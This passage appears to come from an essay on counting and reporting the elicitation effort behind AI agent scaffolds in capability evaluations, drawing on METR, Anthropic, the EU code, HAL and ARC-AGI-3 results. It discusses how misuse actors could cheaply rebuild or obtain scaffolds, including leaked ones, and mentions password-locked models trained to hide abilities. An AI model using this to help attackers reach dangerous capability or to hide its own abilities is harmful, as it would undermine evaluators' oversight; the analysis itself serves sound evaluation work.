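Developers had already trained most of the models in the table to follow instructions before METR began working on them. METR's 2024 study is useful because it compared that training with METR's scaffolding on the same tasks. The models are long obsolete, so the percentages are only of historical interest.

METR assembled 195 tasks, which included repairing servers, writing small programs and answering difficult science questions. It had not used any of them to develop its agents. It first used the simplest scaffold and changed only the model. GPT-4 scored 5% before OpenAI's post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), and OpenAI's June 2023 release scored 30%. METR then kept that release and improved the scaffold. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning,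 and trained a reward model to choose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The score rose to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

A stock that starts with the released model would include METR's work behind the last eight points but exclude OpenAI's work behind the previous 25. That looks like a serious omission if the aim is to count every hour the agent benefited from.

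The gap between the two gains may be smaller than it seems. METR spent only a day or two improving its prompts for the raw model and thought better results were probably possible. It also included some groups of tasks only after seeing a GPT-4 Turbo agent succeed at least once, which may have exaggerated the differences between agents. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service and left many obvious techniques untried, so a better-equipped team might have gained more than eight points from the same release.

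The reward model shows how arbitrary the boundary can be. METR trained it on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions, which would take about 150 hours at one minute each. These hours clearly count as elicitation, because METR was trying to improve the performance of a finished model. OpenAI also used human ratings in its post-training. Similar labour is therefore counted when an evaluator pays for it after release but not when the developer pays for it before release.

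Moving the starting point back to the raw model would remove this inconsistency, but outsiders couldn't calculate the stock, because only OpenAI, if anyone, has the relevant records. Even OpenAI would have to decide which hours to include, since much of post-training serves other purposes, such as giving the model a pleasant tone or training it to refuse harmful requests.

The best cut-off probably depends on the comparison. If two teams test the same release, counting the developer's post-training would add the same unknown amount to both stocks and leave the difference between them unchanged, so the evaluators can safely start from the release. If the models come from different developers, the missing amounts may be very different, and one developer may have already done work in training that another model's evaluators had to do themselves. The omission also matters if thieves steal a raw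 model's weights, since they would have to do the post-training themselves. METR ran the study partly with stolen weights in mind.

An evaluator can state its chosen cut-off in a few words, for example "elicitation work since the June 2023 release". If evaluators leave it out, one could report 580 hours of work and another 5,000 for the same agent, and readers would not know why the totals differ.

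### Hours that made the agent worse

A more basic problem with the effort stock is that an hour of work may add nothing to an agent's performance or may even reduce it. METR's 2024 study also tested two open-source agents, an August 2023 release of AutoGPT and a ReAct agent implemented in LangChain, a popular library for building applications on language models. Both did noticeably worse than METR's basic agent with the same model. AutoGPT had many contributors and must have taken far more hours than the basic agent's short prompt and two tools. GPT-4 with AutoGPT therefore has the larger effort stock, even though it scored lower.

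The ports may have lowered the agents' performance. METR had to modify AutoGPT to run on its own infrastructure, and the LangChain agent performed very poorly until METR gave it the basic agent's methods for shortening long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. METR concluded that small differences in prompting or scaffolding can easily worsen performance by accident. Many of the hours AutoGPT's contributors worked also had little to do with METR's tasks, because they were building a general assistant. A strict count would leave those hours out, but nobody recorded which ones they were.

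A later comparison raises the same doubt. Neither Claude Code nor Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was clearly better than METR's scaffolds on the two models that METR tested in early 2026. Some readers had expected both agents to win easily because so much more work had gone into them.

Defenders of the effort stock can rightly reply that only useful hours should count, but this takes away much of the measure's appeal. To find out whether an hour was useful, evaluators have to run an ablation, which means removing what the hour produced and repeating the test. Once they have done that, they know how many points the component added, and readers learn little more about the model's performance from the number of hours spent on it.

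The stock is more convincing as rough evidence about a single line of development. METR's successive agents tended to improve as it worked on them, though the total gain was too small to distinguish from chance. If a team has kept testing and revising one scaffold on similar tasks for two years, it has probably found most of the serious faults. The same number of hours spread across unrelated projects would be much weaker evidence.

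### Anthropic's count in months

A company can also count accumulated elicitation work in months, without knowing anyone's hours. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, required a comprehensive assessment when a model became "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo one. One trigger was a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The other was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompting and scaffolds.

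The second trigger applied to existing models as well as new ones, so Anthropic could have to reassess an unchanged model because people had since learned to get more out of it. The fresh-effort rule does not account for this, since the improvements could come from work on other models.

Anthropic said it used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric that could estimate the effect of these improvements more precisely. Unlike hours, calendar time cannot be double-counted, because it does not depend on how many teams worked on scaffolds. For the same reason, it does not show how fast progress was during that period.

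Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training improvements had recently been equivalent to about a threefold increase in effective compute per year. At that rate, six months of improvements would be equivalent to an increase of about 1.7 times (the square root of three), well below the fourfold increase in the compute trigger. The previous version of the policy had set the period at three months rather than six, and Anthropic said this had pushed its teams to run frequent evaluations instead of more thorough ones.

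Six months of accumulated improvements is no longer a trigger. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and in the version that took effect that July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the trigger appears only in the changelog entry for 2024. Anthropic now commits to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. The schedule is still based on calendar time, but the policy does not tie it to progress in elicitation.

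## Counting what another actor would have to spend

A risk assessment should use a scaffold's replacement cost, which is what someone else would have to spend to get it now, whatever the lab originally spent. For example, a lab that has put 580 hours into a scaffold may find that the model inside it can carry out a worrying hacking task. Few attackers would do that much work, but if the scaffold is free to download, an attacker could have it running in an afternoon.

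The replacement only has to be good enough to get about the same score, since an attacker has no need to copy the original line by line. Let Sₐ(K, h) be the score that actor a would reach with existing tools K and h hours of their own work. If the evaluator's score was s, the replacement cost in hours is

Rₐ(s) = the smallest h for which Sₐ(Kₐ, h) ≥ s,

where Kₐ is everything the actor can already use. The result is within the actor's reach if they can afford Rₐ(s) hours. The formula is a reconstruction, but official guidance comes close to the same idea.

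### Standards tied to misuse actors

UK AISI uses elicitation experiments partly to work out what malicious actors with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power could get from a model. A scaffold that one group could reproduce with little effort can therefore be impossible for another group to reproduce.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar standard. The European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to at least match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk they are assessing. Their elicitation must also match how the model is expected to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolds or tools.

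This rule sets how good the evaluator's setup must be but gives no method for counting the effort behind it. Still, a developer can hardly match what misuse actors could do without estimating what they could build or obtain. The code also requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, so a developer could not justify a poor scaffold by arguing that the likely attackers are amateurs.

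The chapter doesn't specify how many hours or how much money these actors could devote to elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the requirement with what developers report, such as flexible token limits in cyber evaluations. A reader would still need to know which actor the developer had in mind to judge whether such measures were enough.

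The code does describe one type of attacker in numbers, though its purpose there is to secure models against theft and intrusion. Its "non-state external threats" are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. If "several" means three, ten people working full time would have about 4,800 hours, almost ten times the largest effort reported at AI vs. Humans. They would presumably spend most of those hours on the operation itself, not on elicitation. Under the definition, these attackers also already own major cyberattack infrastructure, which corresponds to Kₐ in the formula. Evaluators could describe misuse actors in the same way, with a budget for new work and a separate list of the tools they start with.

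### Public, private and leaked scaffolds

If a scaffold is public, replacing it takes only the effort of porting it. The invented lab with a stock of 580 hours needed 20 hours to port its scaffold to each new version of its model. If it published the scaffold, a similarly skilled outsider might also need about 20 hours. A basic scaffold takes even less effort to replace. Barbaste and colleagues include a 90-line one in their study for readers to copy and adapt.

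The outsider still has to pay for the model's computing time, and spending more on it can partly make up for a worse scaffold. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared scaffolds on public benchmarks. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as a general-purpose one for about a hundredth of the running cost. Most of the comparisons used the same general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, so the ratio could be very different with another. An actor with plenty of money might therefore skip the engineering and pay for longer runs, an option that a replacement cost given only in hours would leave out.

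If a scaffold is private, an outsider has to rebuild it, which may be impossible if the developer also trained the model to work inside that scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that training Claude within Claude Code could give Anthropic an advantage that outsiders couldn't easily reproduce, though they say they cannot show from their data that this has happened.

A private scaffold can also suddenly become public. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) put the leak at around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Anthropic confirmed to Nolan that "some internal source code" had leaked and blamed human error in packaging a release. The leak did not include the model's weights. Anthropic quickly withdrew the package, but according to *Inside Claude Code*, people had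 already made more than 40,000 copies.

The leak reduced the effort some outsiders would need to build on Claude Code, although the hours Anthropic had spent on it stayed the same. A programmer who wanted to connect the scaffold to another company's model could now adapt the existing code instead of writing a substitute. The leak saved little effort for someone who only wanted to run Claude in the scaffold, because Claude Code was already a commercial product. An evaluator who calls a scaffold "private" should therefore say whether outsiders lack the source code or cannot use the tool at all.

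Even after a leak, the replacement cost includes the work of understanding the code and getting it running without the developer's internal systems. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a leak is less serious if the scaffold is closely tailored to one model, since a thief would also need that model to get the full performance. The cost also depends on who wants the code. A law-abiding company may write its own scaffold to avoid a copyright dispute, whereas a criminal group would probably use the leaked one.

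### Why rebuilding usually costs less

The original developers of a scaffold had to find out which designs work, so their hours include time spent on designs they later dropped. Somebody who knows the final design can skip most of those failures and might need only about as many hours as the developers spent on the parts they kept. Suppose the invented lab spent 300 of its first 500 hours on designs it abandoned. An equally skilled team with a good description of the result could then rebuild it in about 200 hours.

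Companies already copy one another's finished designs. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same scaffolds about three months apart. In that time, OpenAI's Codex adopted, word for word, Claude Code's names for its hooks, the points where users can insert their own code. OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, began to read plugins in Claude Code's format. Nobody recorded how many hours this saved, but the later developers did not have to invent and test their own conventions.

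How much effort a rebuilder saves depends on what they already know. A team that has seen only a private scaffold's scores may have to repeat many of the original failures, and an inexperienced team could take longer than the original developers did.

### Scaffolds that other agents build

Rebuilding may also need much less human work than before. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) describes AHE, an automated system that improves a scaffold without changing the model. It starts from a "seed" scaffold with a short prompt and one tool, a command line. In each round, the agent attempts every task in a benchmark twice. A second agent reads the transcripts and reports why attempts failed. A third agent then edits the scaffold's prompts, tools and other parts, and predicts which tasks each edit will fix. The system checks those predictions in the next round and undoes edits that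 did not work.

Lin and colleagues ran the process on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in all three roles. Ten rounds took about 32 hours. They then tested the finished scaffold on SWE-bench Verified without changing it further.

| Scaffold, with GPT-5.4 in the seed and AHE runs | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, built by people | 47.2% | Not reported |
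| Terminus-2, built by people | 62.9% | Not reported |
| Codex, built by people | 71.9% | Not reported |
| Command-line-only seed | 69.7% | 75.2% |
| AHE, after ten rounds | 77.0% | 75.6% |

Barbaste and colleagues say that AHE reaches 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but Lin and colleagues' own paper gives 75.6%, and 71.9% is Codex's score on the other benchmark. The seed had already scored 75.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so ten rounds of automated work added only 0.4 points, equivalent to two of the 500 tasks.

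The gain on Terminal-Bench 2 was larger, at 7.3 points, but AHE had tuned the scaffold on those same tasks. Its final score of 77.0% also came from its best round, so it is probably somewhat inflated. On the 30 hardest tasks, AHE scored slightly lower than Codex (53.3% versus 56.7%).

The seed's score may matter more for estimating what another actor would have to spend. With one tool and a short prompt, the seed beat OpenCode and Terminus-2 and came within about two points of Codex. The comparison may partly reflect differences in settings, but it suggests that an actor with access to GPT-5.4 could match much of the human engineering on this benchmark with very little work. The actor would need something like AHE only to score higher than the seed.

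The paper gives the scale of the run but not its cost. Ten rounds with two attempts at each of 89 tasks come to 1,780 attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the seed used about 526,000 tokens per attempt and the finished scaffold about 461,000. If the Terminal-Bench attempts were similar, the run used about 900 million tokens on them. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost about $900, plus the cost of analysing transcripts and editing the scaffold. The real figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

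Repeating this run would take human time mainly for setup, and the remaining expense would be computing. The automated process still produced failed designs. The editing agent predicted only about 11% of the tasks its changes would break, and the score fell in some rounds. But a bad edit used up a few hours of computing, where it might have taken up a week of an engineer's time. Measuring replacement cost only in human hours would capture the saving in labour but omit the computing bill, so evaluators should report working hours, money and elapsed time separately.

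The automated system also relied on inherited effort. It used an existing framework that stores each part of the scaffold in a separate file, and a benchmark that scores answers automatically. An actor whose task has no such benchmark would first have to build one. In the first round, another agent also spent up to an hour searching the web for other teams' coding agents. It was instructed to find code, exact settings, and techniques that leading teams had tried without success. That search could have helped AHE avoid some failures, but Lin and colleagues' tests of individual components do not isolate its effect.

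AHE is one of several such systems, and the survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) discusses it alongside AutoHarness and Meta-Harness. *HarnessCompass* (2026) also starts from a command-line-only scaffold, and it restricts what the editing agent may add so that the changes apply beyond the practice tasks. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the public mini-SWE-agent and gives its editing agent reference solutions to practice tasks. An attacker who used either method would benefit from other people's earlier work.

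### Objections to replacement cost

One objection is that the estimate depends on the actor and the date. An estimate for Claude Code made in February 2026 could have been badly out of date by April, although neither the model nor the evaluation had changed. Two evaluators could report very different costs for the same scaffold because one imagined a lone amateur and the other a professional team. A developer that wants to reassure the public has a motive to choose the amateur, because that makes the replacement cost look high.

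Supporters can reply that the risk itself depends on the actor and the date, so a fixed figure would be misleading. Their approach would take extra work, though, because each estimate needs a date and a description of the actor, such as "about 20 hours for an experienced engineer with public tools, as of October 2026". Evaluators should also revise the estimate when a private tool leaks or a better public one appears.

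Tacit skill is harder to count. UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its more intuitive parts as evolving norms among its researchers. An engineer who has read hundreds of failed transcripts may spot a problem in minutes that a newcomer would miss for days, and no published design includes that experience. Wages roughly price this skill for a company that can hire such people, but a criminal group may be unable to recruit them at any ordinary salary.

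Copying the written part of a scaffold may not be enough either. When Lin and colleagues added only AHE's finished system prompt to the seed, the score fell from 69.7% to 67.4%. The evolved tools and the store of lessons from earlier rounds each raised the score when added alone. Automated systems may eventually supply some of the missing skill, but AHE predicted poorly which tasks its edits would break, which suggests that such systems do not yet supply all of it.

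The most serious limitation of this method is that it doesn't measure how thoroughly the evaluator tested the model. Suppose one evaluator downloads a public scaffold, runs it once and fails to notice that the model's file edits keep being rejected. Another spends 400 hours fixing such problems and then publishes the improved scaffold. An outsider could reproduce either setup in a couple of hours, but a low score from the second evaluator is much better evidence that the model cannot do the task.

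## Reporting the setup or its measured gain instead of hours

If those two evaluators both published the transcripts of their runs, a reader could tell the evaluators apart without knowing how long either worked, because only one set would show the rejected file edits. The fourth position generalises this idea by having evaluators report something other people can check instead of hours.

Supporters of reporting the setup or its measured gain can argue that hours are a poor proxy for how well a scaffold performs, since AutoGPT presumably took far more hours to build than METR's basic agent and still scored lower. Evaluators who take this approach run every model in the same scaffold, measure how much the scaffold adds to the score, or say that they know of no easy way to do better.

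### One scaffold for every model

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They made 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at one task, for about $40,000. They found that researchers had previously tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Most published scores for different models therefore also reflected different scaffolds.

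The HAL leaderboard's software connects scaffolds to benchmarks through one short function and records each run's cost and transcript. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, and Kapoor and colleagues say it now takes hours. Since every model on a benchmark gets the same help, a reader can compare two models without knowing how many hours the help took to build.

But running the same code doesn't help every model equally. For most benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues used scaffolds from earlier research, which the developers had presumably tuned on the models of the time. The wording of instructions can also suit one model better than another. AssistantBench includes an instruction not to guess, which lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score because the model withheld answers even when it had found the right information.

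The shared code also needed repairs for particular models. OpenAI removed a setting from its interface for o3 and o4-mini, which broke several scaffolds, and the LiteLLM library at first did not support GPT-5's reasoning. If the HAL team had missed such a fault, the affected model would have scored lower even though it ran in the same scaffold as its rivals. A shared scaffold therefore still requires new work for each model, and a leaderboard score alone does not show how much work each one received.

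ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, has responded to this problem by publishing results from two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which it published in September 2026, gives the new model's scores in both on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shorten long histories through compaction.

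Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, for about $19,000. The two scores come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. At equal settings, the gap between the harnesses ranged from 36 to 80 points.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
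|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had proposed an explanation in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so without it the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but ARC Prize later found a difference in the same direction in its own tests of Astra.

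Changing two settings takes very little work, but they were so effective because of work OpenAI did in training, which no evaluator's record of hours would include. The Standard harness runs every model with the same code, but it removes a kind of memory that some models have learned to rely on. The Provider Adapter harness restores that memory, so its results compare packages of model and tools. ARC Prize keeps both harnesses to answer two separate questions: how models compare through one neutral interface, and how well a model performs with the features its provider designed for it.

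Readers still have to distinguish scores obtained with different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%, while Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness. TNW had itself published the mismatched comparison.

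### Measuring what a scaffold adds

A common scaffold doesn't tell readers how many points the scaffold itself contributed. To find out, an evaluator has to run an ablation, with something simpler in the scaffold's place. In the notation used earlier, the gain from inherited tools K is

G = S(K, h) − S(K₀, h),

where K₀ is the baseline, meaning the tools that replace K in the comparison, and the team puts h hours of fresh work into each setup. The equal h matters. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who ports K carefully and K₀ carelessly could credit K with a huge gain that came from the porting.

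A ten-point gain on one benchmark may be worth more than a ten-point gain on another. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) therefore converts gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an enhancement, and a similar model would need compute C′ to reach that score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

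One of Davidson and colleagues' examples, now mainly of historical interest, is Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Its developers fine-tuned it to use five tools, including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, which took about 0.1% of the compute of its original training. It then outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. They estimate that GPT-3's training used 20 times as much compute, so Toolformer's compute-equivalent gain on those tests was above 20. On question answering, Toolformer outperformed a model trained with seven times its compute, so its gain there was above 7.

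These bounds assume that the larger models used their compute efficiently. If a better-trained model could have matched Toolformer with less compute, the true gain was smaller. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and did not have high confidence in any single estimate. They also left out human labour, so the figure of 20 could represent a week of work or a year. Supporters of the fourth position see this as an advantage because the figure measures what the work achieved, not how long it took.

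### How the baseline changes the gain

The result depends heavily on the choice of K₀. Davidson and colleagues put the gain from LATS, an agent that searches through alternative solutions, at more than 10 on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Their baseline was few-shot prompting, which only shows the model a few solved examples. But according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an earlier study by Kapoor and co-authors found that simple agents did at least as well as LATS on the same benchmark at about a fiftieth of the cost.

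The automated system AHE is another example. Its final scaffold scored 7.3 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 than the command-line seed it started from, 5.1 points higher than Codex, and 29.8 points higher than OpenCode. An AHE developer could truthfully report any of these as the gain.

A small public scaffold is a more useful baseline than no scaffold. A model on its own cannot open a file, so it would score close to zero on SWE-bench, and any working scaffold would get credit for nearly the whole score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, note that Epoch AI recommends mini-SWE-agent for comparing models. If evaluators all used the same version of it, their measured gains would at least share a baseline.

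### Points, tokens and chance

A scaffold can also change how many tokens an agent uses on a task far more than it changes the agent's chance of solving it. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. They divided all the tokens each agent used, including on failed attempts, by the number of tasks it solved.

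| Scaffold | Pass rate, Qwen 3.6 Plus | Pass rate, MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task (Qwen; MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000; 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000; 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000; 1,547,000 |

With the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 points, and most of those differences could easily be chance. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Reporting only the gain in points would suggest that the choice of scaffold hardly mattered, but it might matter more than almost anything else to a user who pays by the token.

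The factor of 40 is probably too high, though. The counts for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode include cached text, such as history the agent resends at each step, while Goose supplies only a single total. With Qwen, that total is about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that keeps resending its history. Vats and Golev list token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The paper is also inconsistent about how many tasks were solved. Four of the six counts of solved tasks in its breakdown of failures are one or two lower than the pass rates imply, and using those counts would make the largest difference in pass rate 10 points.

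Liu and Han found smaller differences in cost when they ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, mostly on SWE-bench Verified. For the five models they reached through an API, they calculated costs from each run's token counts. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another.

They also ran the same agent again with nothing changed, a control that most comparisons of scaffolds leave out. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as repeating the run. Switching models changed 26%.

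Without that control, an evaluator can easily mistake chance for a gain. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another on 445 tasks. When Liu and Han repeated the comparison, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant. They calculate that one comparison on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, and that one on 45 tasks would miss a 13-point difference about half the time.

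Some scaffold effects are too large to dismiss in this way. Zhang and colleagues cite HAL results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% on a small coding benchmark with SWE-Agent and 34% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold. They argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among leading models. Liu and Han's results suggest the opposite, apart from large effects in a few pairings of model and scaffold. Both could be right, since a specialised coding scaffold may be far better than a general one while three mature coding scaffolds perform about equally well.

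Removing one component at a time can also mislead. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code and, in a separate test, the shell (the command line). Each time, Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual result on the 45 hardest tasks. It may still have needed at least one of them, since it could presumably edit files through the shell when it lost the editor. Removing both might have severely hurt its performance.

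They also tried a release of Claude Code from a year earlier, and the result was again within one task of the usual one. A year of Anthropic's work on the scaffold had no detectable effect on these 45 tasks, though that is too few to rule out a gain of several points.

Better measurements would be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that running HAL's evaluations eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. By April 2026, HAL had paused evaluations of new models to work on reliability. An ablation also requires testing at least two setups, so a small team may find it easier to pay for a month of an engineer's work than for a reliable estimate of the resulting gain.

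### Declaring that nothing easy remains

In its 2024 guidelines, METR asks evaluators to use the best available scaffold and then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR takes this to mean that the evaluators don't think another team is likely to do significantly better on the same test, and ideally another team later tries to do so.

The declaration by itself only describes what the evaluators know, so a team that spent an afternoon on the model and never opened a transcript could make it honestly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an easy and large improvement exists. If a careful team that would find it 90% of the time declares that it knows of none, the chance that one exists falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If a careless team that would find it 10% of the time makes the same declaration, the chance only falls to 0.45/(0.45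 + 0.5), or about 47%.

So readers need to know how well the team searched. The team's hours would be some evidence, but METR asks for more direct evidence. Evaluators first work on a set of development tasks and sort the agent's failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as refusals or crashed tools, have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. "Real" failures, such as faulty technical reasoning, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs are failures whose fix on one task may hurt performance on another, as when an agent checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

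Under METR's guidelines, the team has to deal with every spurious failure, including those that first appear in the final test. On the development tasks, it continues until it has addressed all the major types of failure, or the top five causes if new types keep emerging. It also explains in writing why each imperfect run in the final test fell short, so that an outsider can read the transcripts and dispute the explanation. A third party can check all of this without a record of the team's hours. The guidelines were untested as a whole when METR published them, and METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

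METR also suggests testing the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the team can't bring out a known ability, its declarations about other models deserve little trust. Repeating the test on many locked models would give a rough estimate of the "nine times in ten" in the example above, although a deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than an ordinary flaw in a scaffold.

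OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 resembles a second team checking an evaluator's declaration that its scaffold is hard to improve on, though ARC Prize had made no such declaration. If an evaluator had declared this about Sol's 13.3%, two settings would have been enough to refute it. Other cases would be less clear. The second team may succeed with a tool that did not exist when the first team made its declaration, so the declaration needs a date. If the second team fails, that is reassuring only if it tried hard, so readers would want to know about its effort too.

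### What official guidance asks evaluators to record

Official guidance already covers much of the record that these checks need. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full transcripts as well as the log of changes and discarded settings described earlier. It also asks them to record the model version, provider, settings and commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the code. It wants them to label each run as debugging, development or final test, and to report the uncertainty in their results. The Network mentions the human time required as a factor in choosing a benchmark and designing the test, but does not ask evaluators to record it.

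The network takes a middle position on common scaffolds. It holds that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that how strictly to standardise prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. If a test is meant to find out what a model can do, a prompt that works badly on that model reveals little.

The network does not cover scaffold design in its guidance and instead refers evaluators to other documents, including METR's example protocol and NIST AI 800-2, a draft on which NIST took comments until 31 March 2026. It also refers them to the NIST draft for more detail on labelling versions of the evaluation code and documenting its limitations.

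Evaluators who want to describe a scaffold in more detail could start with *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code. It identifies 12 dimensions on which the agents differ, including whether the user or the model controls the main loop. Sharing transcripts is also getting easier. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project converts logs from frameworks such as Inspect into a common format, so other teams can examine a result without paying to rerun the test.

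The commit hash may be the most useful item on the network's list for inherited work, provided that evaluators record one for the scaffold as well as for their own code. If the scaffold is public, readers can look up the version that ran and the changes that led to it, including those by outside contributors. To judge whether a common scaffold favours some models, readers also need to know which models and benchmarks the developers tuned it on, and the history may not show this. A developer could add that in one line, such as "developed on GPT-4 with SWE-bench tasks". If the scaffold is private, outsiders cannot open the version that the hash identifies.

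## Estimating and adding up the work of outside teams

A public scaffold's version history lists every change its developers saved, usually with a name and a time, but not the hours they worked. Anyone counting all the work behind an agent has to estimate those hours from records kept for other reasons.

### What the available records measure

Developers' own statements are the most direct evidence of their effort, but besides the problems with the self-reported hours from AI vs. Humans, only two of the seven listed agents came with a number. Statements made afterwards probably also leave out some of the designs that developers tried and dropped.

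A project's commit history, the record of saved changes to its code, shows roughly how long the project lasted without relying on anyone's memory. It is much worse evidence of how hard people worked. An engineer may read failed transcripts for two days and then rewrite one line of the prompt, while renaming a variable everywhere may change thousands of lines in a minute. Many teams also work in private and publish the result as one large first commit, which hides the earlier work.

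Contributor counts give the same weight to the person who designed the scaffold and the person who corrected a spelling mistake in its manual. A paper's author list may include supervisors who wrote no code, and it leaves out volunteers who joined after publication.

The number of entries in a competition shows how many attempts people made but not how much work each one took. At AI vs. Humans, one agent took 17 hours and another about 500. The total for all seven agents would be about 600 hours if the other five took 17 each, and about 3,000 if they took 500 each.

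Prize money is even weaker evidence of how much work teams did, because people enter for publicity, research or fun as well as money. In theory, teams that cared only about winning the prize would together spend about as much as it was worth. At $100 an hour, Palisade's $7,500 in bounties would have paid for only 75 hours.

### An estimate for SWE-agent

An honest estimate of the work behind SWE-agent, for example, an open-source scaffold built for SWE-bench, has to span a wide range. The 2024 paper that introduced SWE-agent has seven authors, six of whom also wrote the October 2023 paper that introduced SWE-bench.

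Suppose work on the scaffold began around then and lasted between three months and a year. The other assumptions in the table are also guesses, chosen to be about as low and as high as seems plausible. The estimate covers work up to the paper and leaves out all later releases.

| Assumption | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Authors who worked on the scaffold | 2 | 7 |
| Share of their working time | 100% | 50% |
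| Months of work | 3 | 12 |
| Hours in a full-time month | 160 | 160 |
| Authors' total | 960 hours | 6,720 hours |
| Outside contributors | 20, at 2 hours each | 100, at 10 hours each |
| Contributors' total | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Overall total | 1,000 hours | 7,720 hours |

The high estimate is almost eight times the low one. Their geometric mean is about 2,800 hours, and the true figure could be higher or lower by a factor of nearly three. The repository's contributor list would replace two of the guesses with real counts but narrow the range very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from how many of the authors worked on the scaffold and for how long.

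A team that spends 40 hours adapting SWE-agent to a new model could report a stock of between 1,040 and 7,760 hours. Those 40 hours are the only part of the total that anyone measured, and they are much smaller than the uncertainty in the total. If evaluators publish an estimate like this, they should list it separately from their fresh effort.

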